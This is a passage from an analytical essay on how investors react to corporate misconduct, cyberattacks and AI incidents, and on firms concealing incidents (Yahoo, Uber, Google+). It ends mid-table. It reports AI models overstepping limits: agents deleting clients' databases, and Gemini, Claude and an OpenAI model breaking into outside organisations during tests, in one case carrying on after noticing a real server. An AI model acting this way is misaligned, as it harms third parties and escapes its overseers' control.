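The overall reputational penalty was about nine times the fines, or five times the fines and compensation together. It fell entirely on companies that had harmed customers or investors, although the regulators had fined the others more heavily. The loss of profits from practices that the regulator had stopped probably doesn't explain the penalty. Among the cases of harm to customers and investors, the penalty was no larger for misconduct that had clearly raised profits than for misconduct that hadn't.

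The third-party result rests on only fourteen cases, and its margin of error includes an average loss of about 2 percent, so the study doesn't prove that investors ignore harm to outsiders. But the difference between the two groups is statistically significant, and a looser sample with 23 third-party cases also showed no fall.

The usual explanation is that a customer who learns that a bank has cheated other customers can leave or demand a better price or stricter terms, all of which reduce the bank's income. Investors who have been misled can demand a higher return before they provide more money. But a money launderer's victim has no business with the bank to withdraw, and the bank's own customers have learned nothing about how it will treat them. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's results fit this account, since the companies that lost the most reputation tended to rely more on implicit contracts,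 which are promises that customers and suppliers must largely take on trust.

Many investors may deplore pollution and still judge, correctly, that it won't affect a company's sales. This explanation implies that the penalty for harming outsiders could grow if customers began to care enough to change suppliers, or if employees began to leave.

### Cyberattacks as a test of the method

Cyberattacks resemble AI incidents more closely than pollution does, because in both a technical system fails and the company may know about it long before its customers do. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examines 307 attacks on 224 US companies between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders obtained personal information. The average three-day abnormal return was −0.84 percent. It was −1.09 percent when the attackers took financial information,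 such as card numbers, and −0.23 percent when they didn't, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Kamiya and colleagues attribute about 99 percent of a combined $104 billion loss to something other than out-of-pocket costs. This estimate deserves little weight because it covers only 75 attacks, which the researchers selected because the company's shares had fallen. Even if cyberattacks had no effect on share prices, roughly half of all attacked companies would show an abnormal fall by chance, and adding up only those falls would produce a large loss. The researchers also had cost information for only 21 of the 75 attacks and in effect counted the costs of the others as zero.

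Their evidence on what happened to the companies later is more persuasive, because it does not depend on a remainder. They compared companies that had lost customers' financial information with similar companies that nobody had attacked, over the three years before and after. Sales growth fell by about 3.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group, mainly at large companies and retailers, though the estimate is weakly significant. Credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch, and bonuses became a smaller part of chief executives' pay. Return on assets did not change significantly overall.

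*Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021) found less damage. In a stricter sample of 58 first-time breaches, the abnormal fall in share prices was significant only on the day after the announcement. No measure of the companies' performance changed significantly over the next five years, although research spending, dividends and chief executives' pay did change. The two studies used different samples and comparison groups. Together, they suggest that a breach can reduce a company's sales somewhat but rarely transforms its business.

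Share price changes over a few days can also be a poor guide to how much an individual company loses. When the retailer Target disclosed in December 2013 that hackers had taken the data of 70 million customers, its shares fell by 2.2 percent, or $890 million. Kamiya and colleagues report that its annual operating profit then fell by $1.59 billion, although the breach may not have caused all of that decline.

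Shares of other companies in the same industry also lost value, with an average abnormal return of −0.37 percent in the three days around an attack. Investors evidently learned something about the whole industry's risks, so part of the attacked company's loss may reflect those risks rather than damage to its own reputation.

A statistical problem casts doubt on even the average loss. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, studied 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return was between −0.7 and −0.9 percent, depending on the model, which is similar to the earlier results. Converted into dollars, the returns seemed to show that the incidents had destroyed $277 billion of market value.

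An ordinary significance test treats each incident as an independent piece of evidence. But most of the companies were in technology, and their shares tend to move together even after the researcher has allowed for the market. If n companies have an average correlation of r between their unexplained returns, the uncertainty about the average grows by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

Maréchal and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.012. With the 48 companies in one version of the analysis, the factor is 1.25, so even this small correlation increases the uncertainty by 25%.

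The other correction is for volatility. Shares may swing more widely around an incident than in the calm months used as a baseline, so a chance movement can look like an effect in an ordinary test. The t-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty, and values beyond about 2 in either direction conventionally count as significant. In the same version, which covers 126 incidents, the t-statistic was −2.58 before any correction, −2.10 after correcting for the tendency of the companies' shares to move together, and −1.23 after also correcting for volatility.

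Maréchal and colleagues' best estimate is still that shareholders lose a little under 1 percent after a cyberattack. The corrected results would roughly fit either an average loss of 2 percent or none at all, so they don't show that cyberattacks are harmless to shareholders. But they don't support a confident dollar total, because the total depends heavily on a few huge companies. The median loss was only $123 million, whereas a chance movement of 1 percent at a trillion-dollar company adds or removes $10 billion.

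Of the 11 types of incident the researchers tested, only data breaches had a significant effect on their own, an average loss of about 1.3 percent. That would fit the pattern in the British cases, because the victims of a breach are often customers. But the researchers used a 10 percent significance level for this result, and at that level about one of the 11 types would appear significant by chance even if none had a real effect.

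### What this implies for AI incidents

These studies were not designed to measure AI incidents, so applying them to a developer requires asking who would change their dealings with it after an incident.

The clearest case is faulty output for a paying client. If a coding agent deletes a client's database, other clients have reason to fear the same, and many can switch to a rival's model. A penalty of 2.31 percent, the British average for harm to customers and investors, would cost a developer worth $1.5 trillion about $35 billion. That is probably too high, because Armour and colleagues found that the percentage penalty was smaller for larger companies, falling by about 0.28 percentage points with each doubling of market value. Extending that trend from the average company in their sample to one worth $1.5 trillion would reduce the penalty to less than 1 percent. This extrapolation is very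 speculative, because the largest company in the sample was worth £108 billion and the size effect disappeared in some of their checks. But even a 0.5 percent penalty would be $7.5 billion, enough to influence whether a developer tells its other clients about the deleted database.

An intrusion into an outsider's systems is harder to classify. The medical supplier whose files an agent copied during a test is a third party, so the market might not react, as with money laundering, but the developer's customers have more reason to care than a bank's do. A bank's customers learn little about the safety of their savings from its failure to stop a money launderer. A developer's customers may be running the same agent inside their own networks, with access to passwords and private files, and would learn from the intrusion what it could do there. The penalty would therefore depend on what they conclude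 about the product. They may not worry much if the developer blames a badly configured test network, but they probably will if it admits that the agent noticed it was on a real company's server and carried on. The developer therefore has a reason to describe the incident mildly even when it can't hide it.

Harm spread across society looks most like pollution. Suppose criminals use a model to write messages that trick 100,000 people out of $200 each. The victims lose $20 million, but few of them could trace their loss to a particular model, and the developer's business customers would have no reason to expect worse service. The evidence on pollution suggests that the developer's market value would fall by roughly the legal penalty investors expect, which may be nothing. It could fall further if governments responded with new restrictions, but that further drop would reflect expected regulation,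 and rivals' shares might fall too.

If investors ignore such harm, a developer has little reputational reason to conceal it, but also little to prevent it or look for it. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against customers and investors. Larger penalties would give developers a financial reason to prevent the harm, but would also make admitting it more expensive.

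## How have investors reacted to AI incidents?

Investors have had few chances to sell an AI developer's shares in response to a safety incident. OpenAI has no listed shares, Anthropic had none until November 2026, and at Alphabet and Meta a failed AI test is only one piece of news among many about advertising, data centres and their other businesses. Researchers have mostly studied companies that use AI, not those that build it. Their results suggest that investors care about AI risk, but neither the studies nor the best-known single cases establish what a developer loses after a safety incident involving one of its models.

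### Incidents at companies that use AI

The largest estimate comes from *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024), which examined AI incidents at only five American banks and financial companies. It found an average short-term abnormal loss of 21.04 percent, more than twenty times the usual loss after a cyberattack and close to what shareholders lose at the first sign of false accounts. Other financial companies' shares lost 0.13 percent over three days.

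Five companies are too few to support a general claim about AI incidents. The average loss would still be 21 percent if one of them had lost 85 percent and the other four 5 percent each. Even without an outlier, the uncertainty would probably be very large. If the losses typically differed from their average by 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average would be 20/√5, or about 9 points. With only five observations, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, which is about 25 points here, so the interval would include zero.

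Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the companies with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flows than companies without them. The incidents may have caused these problems, but a struggling bank might also be more likely to rush out a badly tested system, and its shares would be more likely to collapse anyway.

Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias*, found that share prices reacted less when the company had already disclosed the AI risk. Perhaps investors had lowered the price when they read the warning, so the company suffered part of the loss earlier rather than avoiding it. Such warnings do seem informative, since Cao, Liu and colleagues found that disclosing AI risk in an annual report predicts a greater chance of an extreme loss. But they may be becoming less informative as they spread, because investors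 can't learn much about one company from a warning that most of its peers also give. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies called AI a material risk, up from 12 percent in 2023.

### How ChatGPT's release changed the price of AI risk

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how investors price AI risk before anything has gone wrong. They examined stock returns around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made the uses and dangers of AI much more obvious. They sorted listed American companies by ESG score, which rates how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9 percent, compared with about +1.0 percent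 for the best-rated fifth.

The relationship was much stronger among companies with more exposure to AI. It came mainly from the social part of the rating, particularly scores for privacy and data security. The worst-rated fifth of companies trailed the middle fifth by 2.3 points, but differences among the better-rated companies were small and statistically insignificant.

Ceccarelli and Wang explain this pattern with a model in which each company has a level of AI use, z, and a quality of social-risk management, s, both between 0 and 1. The probability of a serious incident is

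p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the risk that every company faces, and η (eta) measures how much AI use adds to the risk of a badly managed company. Because of the square, improving s from 0 to 0.5 removes three quarters of the added risk, and going from 0.5 to 1 removes only the last quarter. The expected loss from an incident, L, is also larger at badly managed companies. The company's value is then

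value = (π − p × L) / (r + λ)

where π is the expected yearly cash flow without incidents, r is the return that investors would normally require, and λ (lambda) is the extra return they demand for the risk of a sudden large loss.

Suppose a company expects $100 million a year in cash flow and investors require an 8 percent return, so it is worth $1.25 billion. A 2 percent yearly chance of losing $50 million reduces expected cash flow by $1 million and the company's value by 1 percent. If investors also raise their required return to 8.25 percent because they dislike extreme outcomes, the value falls to $1.2 billion, a total loss of 4 percent. The higher required return accounts for three quarters of that loss.

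Two findings support this explanation. Analysts did not revise their earnings forecasts any differently for badly rated companies, but options that pay out after a severe fall in those companies' share prices became relatively more expensive.

A third result fits less well. Among companies with high AI exposure, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated shares and bet against the best-rated ones gained about 55 percent during 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang treat this as investors' reward for bearing AI risk, but it amounts to about 24 percent a year. If investors had demanded that much extra return indefinitely, the company in the example would have lost three quarters of its value, not 4 percent. Much of the gain probably came from good news that investors hadn't expected.

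Other news on the day of ChatGPT's release is also a problem. The chair of the Federal Reserve signalled slower rises in interest rates that afternoon, and the S&P 500 gained 3.1 percent. Subtracting the market's movement doesn't correct for some companies being more sensitive to interest rates than others. However, badly rated companies again did worse after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, which makes a coincidence less likely.

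The study excluded technology companies to focus on the use of AI rather than its development, so it can't show how investors would react to an incident at Google or Anthropic. At most it suggests an indirect effect: if shareholders value a hospital chain less because of AI risk, its managers have more reason to ask their AI supplier about past failures.

Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, comes closer to the developers by studying major American companies relevant to AI. For each share, the method compares the square of an unexpected movement, u, with the variance, h, that a statistical model predicted for that day:

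shock = u²/h − 1

If a share's unexpected moves are typically 2 percent and it unexpectedly moves 4 percent, its shock is 4²/2² − 1, or 3. A day counts as an AI shock when many AI shares have large shocks and the rest of the market doesn't. Those days coincided with acquisitions, product launches, new versions and regulation. The list doesn't include safety incidents, but the method is designed to detect events that affect the whole industry, so it could easily miss a failure that hurt one developer.

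### Alphabet's bad days

The most famous share price fall after an AI error had little to do with safety. On 8 February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 percent, a loss of about $100 billion in market value, after Reuters pointed out that an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a false statement about the James Webb telescope. The mistake harmed nobody. The day before, Microsoft had launched a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, and Google announced little in response at its presentation on the morning of the fall. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind in search, and the embarrassing advertisement added to that worry.

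The second case is closer to a safety incident, although the harm was mostly offence. On Thursday 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after it had drawn racially diverse soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Alphabet's shares barely moved on Friday, then fell 4.4 percent, or about $80 billion, on Monday 26 February. By then, users had also published strange written answers from Gemini, and commentators were questioning the company's management. An event study with the usual three-day window around Thursday would have missed the fall. Working backwards from the fall to find its cause is also unreliable, because a company as large as Alphabet nearly always has some bad news that could explain it.

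In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three outside companies during a security test. The intrusions dated from May, and The Wall Street Journal reported them first, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) appeared on Axios at 8 p.m. New York time on Friday 18 September, four hours after the stock market had closed. The headline of *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) was premature because it appeared the next day, a Saturday, before trading resumed.

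When trading resumed, the whole market rose. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq gained 2.26 percent on the Monday, helped by chip shares and hopes for talks on the Middle East. Terzo's *Google Says Gemini Hacked 3 Companies on Its Own* (2026) noted that Alphabet closed on Wednesday at $337.83, down 3.8 percent on the week.

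Nearly all of that 3.8 percent fall came on the Wednesday, and two articles linked that day's fall to causes other than the incident. Moadel (2026), in *Alphabet Drops 4%, Meta Edges Higher as AI Rotation Splits Big Tech*, put it at 4 percent and linked it to investors moving money into Meta, which had just launched an AI assistant called Muse. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Down Today* (2026) put it at 3.4 percent and attributed it to Meta's coming conference, cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alphabet's heavy capital spending.

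If the weekly figure starts from Friday's close, Alphabet's shares closed on Tuesday within half a percent of their price before the news. The table compares their movements with the market's.

| Trading days | AI news | Alphabet | Market | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Error in a Bard advertisement | −7.7% | Nasdaq −1.7% | Microsoft's new Bing |
| 26 February 2024 | Criticism of Gemini's images and answers | −4.4% | S&P 500 −0.4% | Doubts about Google's management |
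| 21–22 September 2026 | Gemini's intrusions | about 0% | S&P 500 +1.6% | Chip rally, hopes for Middle East talks |
| 23 September 2026 | Continuing coverage of the intrusions | −3.4% to −4% | S&P 500 −0.7% | Meta's Muse, cheaper rival models |

Alphabet lagged the market by about 1.5 to 2 percent in the two trading days after the news. On a market value of $4.1 trillion, that is at least $60 billion. But if the shares typically move 1.5 percent a day independently of the market, chance could easily explain a lag of that size. Larger movements also happen without an incident. Bannon (2026) reports in *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Up 3.2%* that the shares had gained 3.2 percent during trading on 14 September.

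The market's reaction to Meta is even harder to interpret. CNN reported in August 2026 that one of Meta's models had also hacked another company during testing. According to Moadel's figures, Meta's shares rose 37 percent in the month to 23 September, after the launch of Muse. Any loss of 1 or 2 percent from the incident would be undetectable in a rise of that size.

Event studies often compare a company with an index of its peers, so AI news that affects those peers can also distort the results, as *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) explains. Suppose an incident reduces Alphabet's value by 3 percent, and its competitors lose 2 percent because investors now expect stricter regulation. A comparison with the competitors would show an abnormal loss of only 1 percent. If customers instead moved to the competitors and raised their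 value by 1 percent, the same comparison would show a loss of 4 percent.

Journalists' explanations of market-wide movements don't solve this. The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026) attributed a technology sell-off in the week before 21 September to AI executives' warnings about risk, but also reported that the Nasdaq had risen 0.7 percent that week. A week later, Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, named two influences on a falling market: the war between the United States and Iran, and an attack on the United Nations by an OpenAI model. One day's index is not enough to separate their effects, and OpenAI had no share price.

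### When an incident also shows what a model can do

Investors learn from news of an intrusion that a developer failed to contain its model, but also that the model can break into real companies. Google presented Gemini's behaviour as a success, saying the model had recognised it had gone too far and stopped. Terzo argued that the disclosure supported Google's cybersecurity sales pitch and that the commercial benefit might exceed the damage to its reputation.

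Investors respond to news about AI capability, so an incident that convinces them a model is more powerful than they thought could plausibly raise the developer's share price. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory event study of announcements connected with Anthropic, found that around 24 February 2026 share prices fell most at companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. The same incident can also lower the developer's share price by reducing trust, and the abnormal return measures only the sum of the two effects.

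The contrast between Alphabet's cases fits this idea. Its shares fell sharply after the Bard error, which made Google look incompetent, but fell little, if at all, after the intrusions, which made Gemini look dangerous but capable. Two cases prove very little, especially with so much other news at the time. But if the pattern held, a developer would have less to fear from announcing a dramatic escape than from admitting that its agent had quietly deleted clients' files for a month. The incidents it published could then be accurately reported but unrepresentative of those that occurred.

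### What Anthropic's listing price can't tell us

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, a few months after disclosing that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, the Associated Press reported. Investors were willing to pay well above the offering price for a developer with known incidents.

The incidents may still have lowered Anthropic's share price. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. If the incidents reduced the price by 5 percent, the shares would otherwise have sold for about $87.40, and the company would have been worth about $79 billion more. Even with a loss that large, the public offering could still have been the biggest on record.

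The first-day rise is even weaker evidence, because investors had known about the incidents for months before the sale, and the $83 offer price already reflected any discount they wanted. Banks also tend to price new shares below what the market will pay. American offerings since 1980 have gained a little under 20 percent on average on their first day, so Anthropic's 17 percent gain was ordinary. According to Fortune, the shares then fell below $83 within a week but stood about 45 percent above it by 4 December, so any conclusion drawn from the share price depends heavily on the date chosen.

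Anthropic's competitors had similar problems. Sabin described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, but that stopped being true in September. Customers who disliked Anthropic's record had no obviously safer supplier among the largest developers, and investors who wanted to own a leading developer had no obviously safer option either. An incident that only one developer had suffered might hurt that developer much more, so the first to disclose a new kind of failure takes a risk that later ones don't.

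### Funding rounds, customers and insurers

Before Anthropic's listing, the only prices for the leading independent developers came from private deals, which are a slow and imprecise measure of investors' reactions. xAI announced on 6 January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, while governments were demanding explanations because its Grok model had been producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. The scandal didn't stop the deal. But investors and companies negotiate large rounds over weeks or months, and reports of this one had circulated since November, so the announcement doesn't show whether investors would have demanded a lower price in a round negotiated after the scandal.

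A private valuation can also stay high after an incident because the terms of the deal protect investors from some losses. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 1 percent of a developer, valuing it at $100 billion, and has the right to get that money back before other shareholders if the company is sold. If the developer is later sold for $50 billion, an ordinary 1 percent stake is worth $0.5 billion, but this investor still receives $1 billion. An investor with that protection can accept the same headline valuation after an incident that would have lowered the price of ordinary shares.

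Sales figures measure customers' trust more directly, provided the customers know what happened. Terzo reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew 82 percent in the latest quarter, to $24.77 billion, and that nearly 90 percent of the hundred largest American companies use Gemini Enterprise. Gemini's intrusions happened during that quarter, but the public didn't hear of them until September, so the growth doesn't show whether customers forgive an intrusion.

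Insurers have been warier than shareholders. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. One worry is that a single faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. A blanket exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so it gives a developer no reason to hide an incident to get cheaper cover. Where an insurer does offer cover, a developer that conceals a serious incident in its application may find that the policy is void when it makes a claim.

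## Have companies in other industries hidden incidents, and what did it cost them?

Share prices can react only to incidents that investors hear about. In many of the cases behind the averages above, the company announced the incident itself, so those averages are a poor guide to what happens when a company keeps quiet and somebody else reveals it. Cyberattacks allow a comparison, because hackers, banks and customers sometimes expose an attack that the company already knew about.

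### Cyberattacks that outsiders revealed

In a 2018 study, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne examined 276 cyberattacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They summarised it in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies could stay silent more easily then than they can now, because a 2023 American rule set a deadline for reporting material attacks.

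The researchers sorted the attacks by who disclosed them first. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time. They counted another 47 attacks as withheld because the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed the attack. In the other 86 cases, the company said the attack was immaterial or ignored the reports. This group relies partly on the companies' word, so it may include a few attacks that they hid and then played down.

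After a company disclosed an attack itself, its shares trailed the market by 0.33 percent over the first few days and by 0.72 percent over 30 trading days. When an outsider revealed an attack that the company had withheld, its shares trailed the market by 1.47 percent and 3.56 percent over the same periods.

The researchers used these falls to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company prefers to disclose. Suppose a company says nothing. Investors who suspect a hidden attack will lower the share price anyway, by the probability that there is one, q, times the average damage from hidden attacks, H. A company gains from disclosing if its own attack did less damage than that, and from silence if the attack did more. At the threshold, t, the two choices are equally good:

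t = q × H, so q = t / H

For H, the researchers used the 3.56 percent fall after outsiders revealed an attack. The threshold, t, can't be observed directly, but if the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and t, the average is half of t. The average was 0.72 percent, so t is 1.44 percent and q is 1.44/3.56, or about 40 percent.

The 40 percent is how likely investors must already think an attack is before disclosing becomes the better choice, not the share of attacks that companies hide. The estimate is fragile because the average fall in share price after disclosed attacks was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same formula gives 69 percent with the companies' own damage estimates in place of share prices, and the figure could be as low as 20 percent if the damage isn't evenly spread. The theory also assumes that investors never find out about an attack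 the company hides, although the 47 withheld cases are in the sample only because somebody found out about them. Its basic logic is still plausible. If investors think an attack is unlikely, a company loses little by staying silent, so it will disclose only its minor attacks.

### Did investors punish the attack or the silence?

The difference between 3.6 and 0.7 percent, 2.9 percentage points, probably overstates the effect of concealment, because the withheld attacks were probably worse. On a ten-point severity index, they averaged 4.92, against 4.32 for disclosed attacks. Where companies later reported the damage, it averaged 1.81 percent of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62 percent for disclosed ones. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the damage figures cover only 32 attacks. If the difference in damage is real, it would account for about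 1.2 of the 2.9 points.

The researchers tried to separate the two effects. Among companies that had reported their damage, withholding an attack was associated with a further 2.3 percent fall in share price over the first few days, though this result is only weakly significant. In the full sample, after adjusting for the severity of the attack and differences between companies, shares fell about 1.2 percentage points more after withheld attacks than after disclosed ones.

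In a third test, the researchers no longer found that silence lowered returns. To isolate the effect of silence, they used a difference between states. Some states require companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general, and companies incorporated in those states withheld 12 percent of attacks, compared with 19 percent elsewhere. This test deserves less weight, because breach laws generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is incorporated. Still, the study is compatible with a market penalty for silence of anywhere from nothing to about 2 percent.

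Delay mattered only when an outsider revealed the attack. In 20 cases a company waited at least two weeks and then disclosed the attack itself, and investors reacted no worse than they did to faster disclosures. When an outsider revealed the attack, the average loss was 4.83 percent if the company had known about it for more than two weeks and 1.30 percent if it had known for less time. Severity may also explain some of that gap, but companies seem to lose less when they disclose an attack late than when someone else reveals it.

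Companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts following them and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls than companies that disclosed them. Technology companies accounted for 22 percent of disclosed attacks and 9 percent of withheld ones. Companies whose top executives held above-median amounts of shares and options withheld 33 percent of attacks, compared with 23 percent for other companies. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading while companies were withholding attacks. Managers were less likely to trade this way where state law clearly required disclosure. Leading AI developers are technology companies under close scrutiny, which should make them more open than most, but their executives often own a lot of stock.

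### Bad results come out eventually, but incidents may not

Managers also seem to hold back more ordinary bad news. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) tested this using announcements of dividend changes and earnings forecasts. Suppose one company has good news worth 5 percent of its share price and another has bad news worth the same. If managers let most of the good news leak early but reveal none of the bad news, the first company's shares may rise only 1 percent on the day of the announcement, while the second company's fall by the full 5 percent. They found larger reactions to bad news than to good, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news.

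This evidence is indirect, since investors may also react strongly to bad news because they expect more to follow. Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, used short interest to estimate how much bad news managers knew privately. Short interest is the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold in the hope that the price will fall, and the paper removed the part that other factors explain. Companies with more private bad news by this measure disclosed less of it.

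In an older study, *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, Skinner (1994) examined 93 Nasdaq companies from 1981 to 1990. They volunteered earnings news only about once for every ten quarterly announcements, but they gave advance warning of about a quarter of large negative surprises, compared with less than a tenth of other results. Skinner argued that shareholders often sue when a share price collapses on results day, and that an early warning weakens the claim that managers hid the problem. Managers also lose analysts' trust when they fail to warn them of an unexpectedly bad result.

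However, a warning doesn't prevent lawsuits. Skinner (1997), in *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, found that early disclosures were more common in quarters that led to litigation. This is probably because very bad news prompts both the warning and the lawsuit, and because warning early makes the lawsuit cheaper to resolve. Being sued also seems to encourage early warnings. Among 630 companies that shareholders sued over earnings disclosures between 2001 and 2015, managers issued more bad-news forecasts after being sued, and issued them earlier.

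Fear of lawsuits can lead a company to warn investors about bad earnings but hide an incident, because only the earnings have to come out. A company must publish a bad quarter within months, so its managers can only choose when to tell investors, and fear of a lawsuit favours telling them early. A cyberattack may stay secret forever, and lawsuits follow almost automatically once a company discloses one. Researchers writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog called litigation the probable true reason for silence, although companies usually say that the attack was immaterial. Most AI safety incidents are like cyberattacks, because no regular reporting deadline forces developers to disclose them.

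### Yahoo

Within days of a December 2014 breach, Yahoo's security team learned that Russian hackers had stolen email addresses, birthdates, encrypted passwords and security answers from hundreds of millions of accounts, data the team called the company's "crown jewels". According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018), senior managers and company lawyers received reports about the breach, but Yahoo did not tell its auditors or outside lawyers. For almost two years, its securities filings described data breaches only as a risk.

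It is less clear why Yahoo stayed silent. Its board's review found that senior executives had failed to "properly comprehend or investigate" the breach, according to Fox Business' *Yahoo Finds Failures By Senior Executives in Data-Breach Response*. The excerpt quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons leaves unclear how much of the evidence reached people outside the security team, and the review did not conclude that anyone had deliberately suppressed information. Marissa Mayer, the chief executive, wrote that she learned of the stolen files only in September 2016, according to KQED. Yahoo's silence may therefore have come more from reluctance to investigate than from a plan to conceal the breach, although its users and investors were no better informed.

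Verizon had already agreed to buy Yahoo's main business for $4.83 billion when Yahoo disclosed the 2014 breach in September 2016. The disclosure followed an investigation that Yahoo began after a hacker offered account data for sale. Two months later, law enforcement gave Yahoo files that led it to a separate theft in August 2013, as the company told users in its *Notice of Data Breach*.

Verizon's chief executive suggested cutting the price by as much as $925 million, according to Fortune's *Verizon Wanted a Much Bigger Discount on Its Yahoo Bid* (2017). The companies settled on a cut of $350 million, or about 7 percent. Much of that was probably the cost of having been hacked, though people often cite it as the cost of hiding a breach. Verizon would presumably have paid less for a business with stolen passwords even if Yahoo had announced the theft immediately. The discount also reflected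 the 2013 theft, which Yahoo says it discovered only from the files and so could not have under-reported earlier.

Two other payments are a better measure of what silence cost Yahoo, because both concerned what it had failed to tell investors. It paid the SEC a $35 million penalty. It also settled a shareholder lawsuit for $80 million, according to Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*. Yahoo, rather than Verizon, bore both kinds of liability under the revised deal, according to a statement by Altaba, the company that remained after the sale. Mayer lost a cash bonus and Yahoo's top lawyer resigned.

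### Uber

Uber deliberately kept quiet about a 2016 data breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had been investigating the company's data practices since 2015. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the FTC had sent Uber written questions requiring it to disclose any unauthorised access to personal information. In November 2016, ten days after testifying to the FTC, Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, learned that hackers had broken in again. They took 57 million user records, including 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

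If Uber had disclosed the breach, the FTC would have learned that the problem it was investigating had just recurred. Uber instead paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards people for reporting security flaws, and had them sign nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan's lawyers maintain that the programme was a legitimate way to resolve the incident. The appeals court disagreed (Courthouse News, *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up*, 2025).

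Uber disclosed the breach itself in November 2017, after a new chief executive took over that year and the new management investigated it. Unlike their predecessors, the new managers had little to lose by admitting it, and the admission later helped the company.

Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Department of Justice (2022). Federal prosecutors then agreed not to charge the company, partly because its new leaders had promptly investigated and disclosed the breach (Bloomberg Law, *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Pact With DOJ Over Data Breach*, 2022). A jury found Sullivan, the former security chief, guilty of obstructing the FTC and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today (2025), and the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in *USA v.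 Sullivan* (2025).

### Google+

The data exposure at Google+, Google's former social network, resembles many AI incidents in that nobody could prove harm. In March 2018, Google's engineers found a flaw that had let outside apps read details users had not made public, such as their email addresses, occupations and ages. The flaw had existed since 2015 and could have affected up to 500,000 accounts. Google found no evidence that anyone had misused it, but it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it could not rule out earlier misuse.

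Google fixed the flaw and told nobody outside the company. In October 2018, the Wall Street Journal revealed the decision and an internal memo in which Google's legal and policy staff warned that disclosure would attract immediate interest from regulators and invite comparison with Facebook. Facebook was then in trouble because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Google gave other reasons for its silence, saying it had considered whether it could identify the affected users, whether anyone had misused the data, and whether users or developers could do anything in response.

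Those are sensible criteria for deciding whether to warn users, and Google may have applied them honestly. But the memo is rare direct evidence that a company's staff also considered its reputation before it kept an incident quiet. Google's reputation with governments was at stake, more than its reputation with the users of a failing social network. On the day the Journal published its report, Google acknowledged the flaw and announced that it would close Google+ to consumers. Alphabet's shares fell about 1 percent that day.

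The largest cost came more than five years later, in 2024, when Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing. The shareholders had sued because Alphabet stated in its quarterly reports in April and July 2018 that its risks had not materially changed. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2021. The settlement was nearly fifty times the $7.5 million Alphabet had paid in a settlement with users whose data it had exposed.

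The table compares the main payments that resulted from not disclosing incidents in the three cases. It leaves out Verizon's discount. The $148 million that Uber paid also covered complaints about its security.

| Company | Time from discovery to disclosure | Main payments | Approximate share of company's value at disclosure or, for Uber, in 2016 |
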